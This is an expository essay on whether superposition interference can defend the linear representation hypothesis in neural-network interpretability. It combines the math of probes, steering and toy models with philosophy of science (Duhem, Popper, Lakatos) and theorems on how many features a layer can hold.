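# Superposition interference as a defence of the linear representation hypothesis

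## Features as directions, superposition and interference

Each layer of a neural network, such as a language model, turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. The linear representation hypothesis is that every concept the network represents ("the text is in French", "the text mentions a dog") has a fixed direction in the space of those numbers, and that the concept's strength is how far the activations extend along that direction. Much of interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute internally, relies on this hypothesis because it gives researchers simple ways to read, delete or strengthen a concept.

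These methods work imperfectly. A readout is sometimes wrong, deleting a concept can leave traces of it, and an adjustment meant for one concept can disturb another. Such failures could be evidence that the network doesn't store the concept along a direction. Defenders of the hypothesis often reply that a layer stores many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and that this overlap causes errors even when the storage is perfectly linear. Storing more concepts than dimensions is called superposition, and the resulting error is called interference. How much this reply can explain, and whether any observation could count against it, depends on what exactly superposition implies.

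### Basic terms

An activation vector y is the list of d numbers that a layer produces for one input, where d is the layer's number of dimensions. A neuron is one of the d positions in the list. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network may store. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that gives every text a number zᵢ, for instance 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it is not. The number depends on the text alone, so a feature exists whether or not any network stores it. A layer stores m features, of which k are active, meaning nonzero, on one input. Features are sparse when k is a small share of m. For example, a feature that is active only on texts about dogs is zero on most texts.

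This definition leaves open which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. They also pointed out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

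Whether a model's features appear linear can depend on which features researchers look for, as a case from the board game Othello shows. Researchers trained a language model on lists of Othello moves and found that a small nonlinear network could recover the state of every square (empty, black or white) from the activations, while linear methods could not. This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, suggested that a different set of features might turn out to be linear. In a comment printed with that paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda later reported that linear methods succeed when the features are "my colour" and "the opponent's colour" instead of black and white, because the model plays both sides. The linear methods had failed because the experimenters looked for the wrong features,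 not because of superposition.

Four methods recur in the discussion. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted on labelled examples to predict a feature's value. For a yes-or-no feature, a threshold turns the sum into an answer. Linear erasure edits the activations so that no linear probe can predict a concept better than a constant guess. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, and researchers hope the entries match the features of the original network.

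### The readout equation

A layer has a linear representation of m features if its activation vector is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The vector aᵢ is the representation vector of feature i, the direction along which the network writes the feature. Only this final writing step has to be linear. Detecting sarcasm in a text may take a complicated computation, but the network can still represent the result along a single direction.

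A linear probe for feature i has a probe vector bᵢ, which holds its weights. Its output is the dot product bᵢ·y: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Putting the sum above in place of y gives

bᵢ·y = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), with the sum over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the signal, which equals the feature's value if the researcher scales the probe so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1. The second term is the interference. An inactive feature adds nothing to it because its zⱼ is zero. An active feature adds its value times the dot product of its representation vector with the probe vector, which raises the reading if the product is positive and lowers it if the product is negative.

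The overlap in this equation is between a probe vector and the other features' representation vectors. Two representation vectors can lie close together without causing probe errors. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles. The cat probe is perpendicular to the happy vector and the happy probe to the cat vector, so both probes read their features without error. Such probes exist whenever the representation vectors are linearly independent (none of them is a combination of the others), which requires m to be no larger than d. Overlap between two representation vectors is therefore not enough to attribute a probe's error to interference, at least if the probe's weights could be chosen freely.

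If the features can vary independently, perfect probes for all of them are impossible once m exceeds d. The products bᵢ·aⱼ form an m × m matrix, and perfect readout would require it to be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But it is the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix, so its rank is at most d.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show this. The features are represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2) and a₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two is −½. Each feature has the value 1 when active and is read along its own representation vector, so bᵢ = aᵢ.

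| Active features | Activation vector | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, its probe reads the correct value and the other two probes read −½ instead of 0. When two are active, their probes read half the true value. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that when all three are active, the vectors cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

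Changing the probe for feature 1 can move the interference from one feature to another but cannot remove it. The vector b₁ = (1, 1/√3) still reads feature 1 at full strength and is perpendicular to a₂, so feature 2 no longer interferes. But its product with a₃ is now −1 instead of −½. Because the three representation vectors add up to zero, the two interference products of any correctly scaled probe for feature 1 add up to −1.

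The same kind of product governs the other methods. Steering along aᵢ with strength c changes the readout of another feature l by c(bₗ·aᵢ). Elhage and colleagues warn that under superposition one cannot simply delete a direction either, even one known to be a feature direction. In the triangle, removing the component along a₁ eliminates feature 1, but it leaves features 2 and 3 pointing in opposite directions along the one remaining axis, where they interfere with each other more than before.

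### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers first turned to superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help store more than one. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features with values z₁ and z₂ lie along perpendicular axes, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees. The first neuron now carries (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and the second (z₁ + z₂)/√2, so both respond to both features. The representation vectors are still perpendicular, so a probe along either one returns its feature's exact value, with zero interference. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to argue that a definition of superposition has to refer to the feature directions, because neuron responses change with the choice of axes and the dot products between directions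 do not.

Elhage and colleagues argue that applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately encourages features to line up with neurons. They contrast such layers with word embeddings and the residual stream (the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to), where any rotation would work equally well. A code can spread every feature over every neuron without any superposition, so polysemantic neurons are poor evidence for the interference that the defence relies on.

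### Linear representation without linear accessibility

The equation for y describes how the network stores its features, but it does not guarantee that a weighted sum can recover them. Elhage and colleagues treated the two as one when they listed linear accessibility among the benefits of linear representation, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Garg and colleagues treat them as separate claims. A feature is linearly accessible, within an error ε over a given set of inputs, if one fixed probe vector bᵢ satisfies |bᵢ·y − zᵢ| < ε on every input in the set.

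Shi and colleagues fully work out the smallest example of the gap, which has two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently active with probability p and has the value 1 when active. The "vectors" are the numbers 1 and −1, so the representation y = z₁ − z₂ is linear by construction.

The two features each have variance p(1 − p), and y has twice that variance because it contains both. The squared correlation between z₁ and y is therefore ½, so the best linear readout of z₁, including a constant, explains half the variance of z₁. This share stays the same as the features become rarer, because the signal and the interference shrink together. The best readout is p + y/2, which gives about ½ when only feature 1 is active and about −½ when only feature 2 is active, so it is wrong by roughly one half in both cases.

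A ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applied to y, it correctly gives 1 when only feature 1 is active and 0 when only feature 2 is active, since y is then −1. The output is wrong only when both features are active and cancel, which happens with probability p². Dividing the mean squared error p² by the variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an explained share of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. The ReLU readout does better than the linear one only when p is below one third, because the features collide too often at higher values.

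So a linear probe can perform poorly even when the network stores the feature linearly and its next, nonlinear layer can use it almost without error. To this extent the defence is mathematically sound. But the word "probe" is ambiguous, because a classifier that declares feature 1 present whenever y exceeds ½ is also usually called a linear probe. That classifier errs only on the collisions, which are 1 input in 100 at p = 0.1, so its accuracy is near-perfect even though a linear regression on the same code explains only half of the feature's variance.

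Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an activation function to the end of a probe does not significantly raise the number of features a layer can make accessible. Their standard is stricter than the averages above because it requires correct answers on every combination of up to k active features. The one-dimensional code fails this standard for k = 2, with or without a ReLU, because the combination of both features cannot be read. That failure has little effect on the averages because it is rare.

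### The toy models of 2022

The idea that networks pack extra features into overlapping directions is older than 2022, but Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown this in a neural network. They built networks small enough to inspect completely. The input was a list of artificial features, each equal to zero with a set probability (the sparsity) and otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The network compressed the list into fewer dimensions with a linear map, then estimated the original values by reading each feature along its own representation vector, adding a constant called a bias, and applying a ReLU. A comparison network omitted the ReLU. Training minimised the squared reconstruction error, weighting each feature's error by an importance the experimenters had assigned.

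One run had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The network without a ReLU always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were dense, so that most were active at once, the network with a ReLU did the same. As sparsity increased, it began to store extra features, the less important ones first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At high sparsity all features, including the most important, shared dimensions, and the biases turned negative. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results. The paper's simplest illustration has five features in two dimensions. The network stores two of them at right angles when the features are dense, four in two opposite pairs at 80 per cent sparsity, and all five in a pentagon at 90 per cent.

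Why the ReLU made the difference can be read from the training error. For the purely linear network, under slightly simplified assumptions about the data, Elhage and colleagues write it as the sum of two parts. With Iᵢ for importance and |aᵢ| for the length of a representation vector, they are

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |aᵢ|²)² and Σ Iⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)², the second over all pairs i ≠ j.

The first part falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second part is the penalty for interference, which grows with the square of each overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative. In a linear network, this penalty always cancels the gain from storing more features than dimensions.

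With a ReLU, the error from interference depends on the sign of the overlap and on how many features are active. When features are rare, nearly all inputs have at most one active feature. On an input with a single active feature, every negative overlap pushes the readout of some inactive feature below zero, and the ReLU sets it back to zero, the correct value. A negative bias can also remove the error from small positive overlaps, but it lowers the readouts of active features too. Errors remain on inputs where several active features interfere with one another. In the two-feature code, with equally important features, storing one and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p, while storing both in opposite directions gives 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half.

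Elhage and colleagues trained many such two-feature networks while varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. Each network either ignored that feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored it in the opposite direction to the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

Several outside groups, including researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the basic results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the two-feature case exactly (without biases) and found an outcome missing from the paper, in which two common and important features point in nearly the same direction. The replications concern toy networks, though, where the experimenters knew the features because they had invented them, and chose to make the data sparse and independent. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks,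 and thought the geometric patterns were less likely to carry over than superposition itself.

### Refinements since 2022

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives that when features are rare, independent and alike, an arrangement without superposition is never the best one. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a general mathematical description of the geometries that form in the original toy model. Garg and colleagues bound the number of dimensions needed for a linear readout to work on every input, and Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires it to work only on most inputs. Vompa also distinguishes false positives, where interference from all k active features makes an inactive feature look present, from false negatives, where interference from the other k − 1 active features makes an active feature look absent.

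More importantly, interference can help a readout instead of just adding noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The directions for the months of the year formed a circle. In such a network, "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", and this addition is mostly right because the two words usually appear together. The rank argument above assumed that features vary independently. If their values instead vary within a space of no more than d dimensions, a linear readout can be exact for more than d features.

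Overlap between two features' directions also matters only when the features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines a measure of effective interference that is zero for features that never co-occur, however closely their directions align. To attribute an error to superposition, a defender of the hypothesis therefore has to know which features were active on the inputs where the error occurred, as well as which directions overlap. Interference between correlated features can also help a probe. A "Christmas" probe fit on ordinary text, for example, can get part of its accuracy from overlap with the December feature. Prieto and colleagues note that interference will no longer line up properly with the signal on inputs whose correlations differ from those in training. On a text about Christmas in July, the probe would lose the help it normally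 gets from the December feature.

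## What an auxiliary hypothesis is and how interference serves as one

A researcher who expects a "Christmas" probe to work on texts about Christmas in July relies on the linear representation hypothesis, but she also assumes that her labels are correct, that the probe had enough training examples, and that other features interfere no more on the new texts than on the old ones. Philosophers of science call these extra assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the probe fails, the network may still store Christmas along a direction, because any of these assumptions could be false instead. Researchers who attribute the failure to interference reject the assumption about other features.

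### Why a failed prediction does not refute a theory by itself

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, made the general point early in the twentieth century. He argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, that physicists can never test a hypothesis alone, because they need a whole group of other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they learn that the group contains at least one error but not where the error lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) puts the reasoning in three steps, which amount to this:

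- If the theory and the auxiliary hypotheses are all true, we will observe O.
- We do not observe O.
- So the theory and the auxiliary hypotheses are not all true.

Duhem's best-known example is a dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Physicists took an experiment by Foucault to show that light travels faster in air, and many thought this settled the dispute. Duhem replied that the result showed only that the particle theory and its assumptions about how water and air act on the particles could not all be true. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

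The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street and then sees none there may conclude that she is on a different street, or even that she is hallucinating. Quine held that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by making large enough changes to other beliefs. He thought some of these changes were more sensible than others. In his view, people prefer simple theories and try to change as few beliefs as possible, starting with the least central. But on his account, how central a belief is seems to depend on how unwilling people are to give it up, which is not evidence that the belief is true. Probes, steering and SAEs all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, so researchers have a motive to give up almost anything else first.

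Logic alone does not dictate which assumption to drop, but further evidence can still make one choice much better than another. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that people who draw radical conclusions from Duhem and Quine confuse this weak claim about logic with the stronger claim that every rescue is equally good.

### Neptune, Vulcan and the rules for rescuing a theory

Astronomers twice faced this choice over Newton's theory of gravitation. Uranus did not follow the orbit calculated from the theory. The calculation also assumed that the solar system had only seven planets, and astronomers questioned that assumption instead of the theory. Adams and Leverrier worked out where an eighth planet would have to be to disturb Uranus in the observed way, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's closest point to the sun also shifted over time in a way that Newton's theory did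 not quite account for. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. No such planet existed, and nobody explained the shift satisfactorily until Einstein developed his general theory of relativity.

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted a rule for separating acceptable ways of rescuing a theory from unacceptable ones. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he conceded that people can always save a theory by adding a hypothesis ad hoc, changing a definition, or distrusting the experimenter or the theorist. He proposed to accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the theory more testable, so that the theory rules out more with it than without it. His example of a bad one is the proposal by FitzGerald and Lorentz that moving bodies contract. In his view, it only restored agreement with the experiment in which Michelson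 and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper considered Neptune a legitimate rescue because the assumption of an eighth planet yielded a new prediction, the planet's position. His rule excludes rescues that cannot be tested. The Vulcan hypothesis seems to meet this standard too, since anyone could look for a planet between Mercury and the sun, even though Vulcan turned out not to exist.

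In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) offered a criterion that separates the two cases. He argued against Popper that scientists don't abandon a theory merely because facts contradict it. They work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as the programme is progressive. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts that neither rival programmes nor common knowledge would lead one to expect, and if observers then find some of those facts. Neptune met both conditions, while Vulcan met only the first. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its defenders only accommodate known facts, with hypotheses "cooked up after the event".

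Adams and Leverrier calculated Neptune's position from the same deviations in Uranus's orbit the planet was supposed to explain. So there is nothing wrong with inventing an auxiliary hypothesis in response to a failed prediction. Neptune counted as a success because the hypothesis also had a consequence astronomers could check separately with a telescope.

Lakatos was also more patient than Popper. He allowed scientists to keep working on a hard core before they had a testable account of what had gone wrong, and he thought a degenerating programme could recover. By this standard, a researcher who cannot yet measure interference may reasonably keep using the linear representation hypothesis, but she can't count the failures of her probes as explained.

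### The interference explanation as an argument

In Lakatos's terms, linear storage is part of the hard core of much interpretability research, and superposition belongs to the protective belt. Superposition is not purely ad hoc, because researchers turned to it to explain neurons with several meanings rather than to excuse bad probes, and the toy models of 2022 showed that training can produce it. But an idea with independent support can still be the wrong explanation of a particular failure. Astronomers already knew that unseen planets could exist when they proposed Vulcan, which turned out not to exist.

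Written out in full, the interference explanation has four premises:

1. The network stores the concept linearly, as a fixed direction multiplied by the feature's value.
2. The layer stores more features than it has dimensions.
3. So every linear readout contains cross-terms, which are contributions from other active features.
4. The observed failure has the size and pattern that such cross-terms produce.

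Therefore the failure does not count against linear storage.

The defence is not circular, because it assumes linear storage only to work out what researchers would observe if the hypothesis were true. They would observe the same failure, so the failure does not refute the hypothesis. It does not support the hypothesis either, because a nonlinear encoding might also produce it.

Premise 3 doesn't quite follow from premise 2. The rank argument rules out perfect probes for all the features at once, at least if the features vary independently, but it doesn't show that every probe is imperfect. In the toy models, an important feature could have a dimension to itself while less important ones shared dimensions. A defender therefore needs some reason to think that the concept in question overlaps with others.

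Premise 2 also depends on what counts as storing a feature. Shi and colleagues say that features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified type can recover each feature to a specified tolerance. Under this definition, anyone who blames superposition for a linear probe's failure is also claiming that some other decoder would succeed. Finding such a decoder would support premise 2 but would not settle the dispute, because a nonlinear decoder can also succeed when the network encodes the concept nonlinearly.

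The explanation depends mainly on premise 4, because the first three premises are compatible with any amount of interference, from negligible to overwhelming. Suppose that, without interference, a probe would output 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and that the classifier answers "present" when the output is above a threshold of ½. On each input, 20 other features are active, each with the value 1. If the dot product of each feature's representation vector with the probe vector is between −0.01 and 0.01, the interference is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 in either direction, which is too little to push the output across the threshold. If the classifier is still wrong on 30 per cent of inputs, interference cannot be the reason, even if premises 1 to 3 are true. If the dot products can be as large as 0.1, the interference could reach 2, which is more than enough to cause errors.

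Whether interference can explain the errors depends on where they occur as well as how many there are. Errors from interference should occur only on inputs where the overlapping features are active. The same error rate spread evenly over all inputs would need a different explanation.

It is hard to check whether there is enough interference to explain a probe's failure because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the features of a trained network are usually unknown. A defender can use general theory to show that some interference is likely without ever finding out whether there is enough. The defender can then explain any result by saying that the network stores the concept linearly, with little interference if the probe is accurate and a lot if it is inaccurate. Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined one man who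 pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save the child, and argued that a psychoanalyst could explain both.

A defender can also make premise 4 true by definition, by calling whatever error a linear probe leaves "interference". If she wants to start from the errors, she can instead reason as astronomers did when they predicted Neptune. She can work out which features would have to interfere, and by how much, to produce those errors. She can then collect new texts in which those features are active and check whether the probe's reading shifts by the predicted amount.

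### Published uses of the explanation

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give the first three premises almost exactly for probes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They assume that activations are linear mixtures of concepts and that there are more concepts than dimensions. A flat boundary between two classes in concept space can then become curved in activation space, "making linear probes insufficient". They expect the problem to be worst when concepts appear in new combinations, so a probe can be perfect on its training distribution and fail outside it. This is a prediction about the pattern of errors, as premise 4 requires.

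Barin-Pacela and colleagues also defend superposition itself against earlier work suggesting that linear probes outperform SAEs at classifying inputs that differ from the training data. They write that such failures are "not an indictment of the superposition hypothesis". They first blamed the SAE's encoder, which computes its answer in one fixed step instead of searching for the best solution for each input. Through experiments, they then traced most of the failure to the directions in the SAE's dictionary. So researchers can sometimes find out by experiment which auxiliary hypothesis is at fault, even though they cannot do so by logic alone.

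The evidence that researchers use interference to explain the side effects of steering is second-hand. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) write in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that the earlier literature viewed unintended effects on other features as "primarily a consequence of random superposition". They instead propose that directions overlap because the concepts are related in meaning. For example, moving a word towards "beautiful" may also make the model associate it more with "kind". They point out that a space with more than 1,000 dimensions has room for enormously many nearly perpendicular directions, so a shortage of room does not by itself explain large overlaps between related concepts.

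Both accounts are compatible with linear storage, but only the random superposition account relies on premise 2. They also predict different side effects from steering a concept. If the overlaps are accidental, the concept's meaning should not help predict which other concepts change, whereas if the overlaps reflect meaning, the changes should be mainly in related concepts. A defender who attributes every side effect to superposition has not said which pattern she expects.

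For ablations, which delete a direction from the activations, the explanation given here is a reconstruction, not a quotation. It starts from the warning by Elhage and colleagues that one cannot simply delete a direction under superposition. Removing the unit vector a₁ from every activation vector turns the representation vector of another feature j into

aⱼ − (a₁·aⱼ)a₁.

If aⱼ also has length 1, its squared length falls by (a₁·aⱼ)². In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, the dot products are −½, so deleting one feature removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others. A defender could use this formula to explain why an ablation aimed at one concept damages another, and to predict how much. If the dot product is 0.1, the other concept loses only 1 per cent of its squared length. If the model then could not use that concept at all, the direct overlap between the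 two directions would be a poor explanation.

### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

Whether an error counts against the linear representation hypothesis also depends on what the hypothesis claims. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers used it to mean different things. They use Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are represented as linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are.

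A single counterexample would refute the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates. One type of recurrent network appears to store the position of a word in nested layers, like those of an onion. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Defenders can still appeal to superposition, because a circular arrangement alone does not prove that the encoding is nonlinear. The months also formed a circle in the toy network of Prieto and colleagues, which stored its features linearly.

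The weak version is much harder to refute because it claims only that some features are represented linearly. Lee and colleagues imagine its defenders replying to any counterexample that it "wasn't one of the *some* features". Popper observed that nobody can disprove a bare claim of existence such as "unicorns exist", since if we fail to find a unicorn in one place, there could still be one elsewhere. The weak version is also a claim of existence, though researchers have already reported many examples that support it. We can't conclude anything from it about the next feature or model, yet Lee and colleagues found that many papers cite the hypothesis to justify using linear methods on features and layers for which nobody has tested it.

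They propose to replace the general hypothesis with separate claims about individual features. To make such a claim, a researcher fixes the model, the layer, the feature, the distribution D of inputs, a loss function ℓ that measures how bad an error is, and a tolerance ε. Let y(x) be the activation vector for input x and z(x) the true value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b such that

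the average of ℓ(W·y(x) + b, z(x)) over D is at most ε.

For a yes-or-no feature, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss is then the error rate, so a tolerance of 0.05 means that some linear probe must reach 95 per cent accuracy. To test whether the model uses the representation, Lee and colleagues separately require that a specified edit to the activations produce the corresponding change in the model's output.

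This definition has no term for interference, but the tolerance, ε, can allow for it. Suppose a researcher expects 95 per cent accuracy and her best probe reaches 80. If she attributes the missing 15 points to interference, she can raise ε from 0.05 to 0.2, and the feature then counts as linearly represented. Lee and colleagues ask researchers to fix ε but do not specify when. The requirement to fix it before seeing the result comes from Popper, whose criterion Lakatos summarised as a willingness "to specify in advance" what would count as a refutation. A defender can meet this requirement by estimating the interference first and deriving ε from the estimate.

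The claim that a feature is linearly represented becomes empty if the error tolerance is too loose. If a feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, a probe that outputs "no" regardless of the activations has an error rate of 0.1. At any tolerance of 0.1 or more, the feature therefore counts as linearly represented in every layer of every model, including layers that carry no information about it.

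The choice of loss leaves similar room for adjustment. In the code that stores two features in one dimension, a rare feature passes easily if the loss counts wrong answers, but fails if the loss is squared error and the probe must explain 90 per cent of the variance. The condition for use is looser still, because it does not specify how large a side effect on other concepts may be before a steering experiment counts as a failure.

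Because the definition concerns what a linear probe can read, it also describes linear accessibility rather than linear storage. Barin-Pacela and colleagues complain that researchers routinely overlook this difference. Someone who defends only linear storage may accept that a feature fails the test without changing her mind, but then she cannot cite the hypothesis as a reason to expect linear probes to work.

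Redefining the feature is another way to escape a bad result, and sometimes it is correct. Lee and colleagues report that in the Othello case, the new definition raised the accuracy of linear probes from between 62 and 75 per cent to 99 per cent. Popper allowed researchers to change a definition if they treated the revised theory as a new one and tested it again, and the new Othello definition passed a test it could easily have failed. If defenders had instead blamed the low accuracy on interference, they would have been right that the storage was linear but wrong about why the probes failed, and they would have had less reason to keep looking for the better definition.

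### What the critic assumes

A critic who concludes from a probe's poor performance that the network encodes a concept nonlinearly also relies on an auxiliary hypothesis. Her conclusion follows only if interference is small, since large interference could make the probe do badly even if the storage were linear. This happens in the code with two features in one dimension, where the storage is linear but the interference is as large as the signal. She also has to rule out that the probe had too little training data or, as in the Othello case, that she chose the wrong feature.

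Saying only that the encoding is "nonlinear" does not help either. Almost any pattern of errors is compatible with some nonlinear encoding, so the claim is as flexible as an appeal to interference of unknown size. Lakatos held that "there is no refutation without a better theory". By that standard, a critic does better to propose a particular encoding, such as one that places the days of the week on a circle, and derive from it which days a linear probe should confuse.

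The critic and the defender therefore need the same measurements. In the example with 20 other active features, dot products of at most 0.01 would be strong evidence for the critic, if the probe was well trained and the feature well chosen. Dot products of around 0.1 would leave the question open, because the interference might or might not add up to enough to cause the probe's errors.

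## How many features a layer can hold and still be read linearly

Researchers usually can't measure the dot products that would show whether interference explains a probe's errors. Theorists instead calculate how many dimensions d a layer needs for accurate readouts if it stores m features, with at most k active at once. If a real layer has fewer dimensions than that, a defender of the linear representation hypothesis seems to have a general reason to expect errors.

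How many features a layer can hold depends on the decoder and on which inputs it has to handle. A nonlinear decoder needs d of order k log(m/k). Linear probes that must work for every combination of active features need nearly k² log m. If they only have to work for most combinations, and the feature directions are random, k log m is enough.

### Nonlinear decoders

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here the long list contains the m feature values and the measurements are the d activations. With more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists of feature values fit the same activation vector, so a decoder needs a rule for choosing among them. One rule, basis pursuit, is to choose the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

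With the three features at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions, the activation vector (1, 0) could come from feature 1 with the value 1, or from features 2 and 3 with the value −1 each. It fits every list of feature values of the form (1 + t, t, t). The sum of the absolute values is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit correctly chooses feature 1 alone. But if features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, basis pursuit gives the wrong answer, because feature 3 with the value −1 produces the same activation vector and has a smaller sum.

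Garg and colleagues cite a classical theorem that Candès, Tao, Donoho and others established around 2006. For d of order k log(m/k), basis pursuit can exactly recover every list with at most k nonzero values if the representation vectors have a certain property, which random vectors usually do. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain this property by noting that two different lists with k nonzero values each differ in at most 2k places. If the map from feature values to activations roughly preserves the length of every list with up to 2k nonzero values, it cannot send two such lists to the same activation vector.

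The theorem covers every combination of k features, but only for suitable representation vectors. Shi and colleagues stress that researchers have to check this condition before applying the theorem to a trained network. The decoder also has to know the vectors, and the SAEs of Barin-Pacela and colleagues failed mainly because their directions were wrong. An iterative decoder given the true directions of the simulated data recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data.

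### Linear probes for every combination

A linear probe uses the same weights on every input, so it cannot find the sparsest explanation of each activation vector. Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be for all m features to be linearly accessible, within an error ε, whenever the feature values lie between −1 and 1 and at most k of them are nonzero. The representation and probe vectors can be chosen freely, but the same choice must work for all features and all such combinations of values.

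They first prove that d of order k² log m is enough. Their construction reads each feature along its own representation vector and uses unit vectors whose dot products with one another are all smaller than ε/k. Since at most k features are active, the total interference stays below ε. To find such vectors, they set each entry at random to 1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two of these vectors is an average of d random signs, and the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most δ if

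d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

Setting μ = ε/k gives the factor k². The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k, the number of features the layer can store while still allowing accurate linear readouts can grow exponentially with d.

Garg and colleagues also prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). They suppose that a smaller layer meets the standard and derive a contradiction. The products bᵢ·aⱼ form an m × m matrix whose rank is at most d and whose diagonal entries are close to 1. The proof then has four steps:

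1. The mathematician Noga Alon showed that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, some product between different features therefore exceeds ε/k in size.
2. A single product of that size does little harm, because it uses only a fraction 1/k of the error tolerance. So Garg and colleagues apply Alon's result to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, which shows that each group contains an interfering pair.
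3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, gives the smallest number of interfering pairs for which this is possible. There are enough of them that at least one probe has 2k products larger than ε/k.
4. At least k of those products have the same sign. On an input where exactly those k features are active at full strength, the interference adds up to more than ε, which contradicts the assumption.

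The proof allows probe vectors to differ from representation vectors, so nobody can escape the bound by choosing better probes.

In another theorem, Garg and colleagues prove a bound on d of the same order for probes that only have to detect whether a feature is active. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the probe's output must exceed some threshold exactly when the feature is active, but it no longer has to be close to the feature's value.

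This theorem is also why a bias and an activation function do not help a probe if the activation function is monotone, meaning that its output never decreases as its input increases. Suppose that ReLU(w·y + c) is positive exactly when a feature is present. Then w·y is greater than −c on exactly those inputs, so the weights w with the threshold −c already make a working linear classifier.

Vompa applies this to SAEs and concludes that standard SAEs face the same limit as linear probes. SAE encoders usually compute weighted sums, add a bias and apply a simple activation function. An encoder that works in several steps can avoid this limit. In matching pursuit, for example, the encoder finds the strongest feature, subtracts its contribution and searches what remains.

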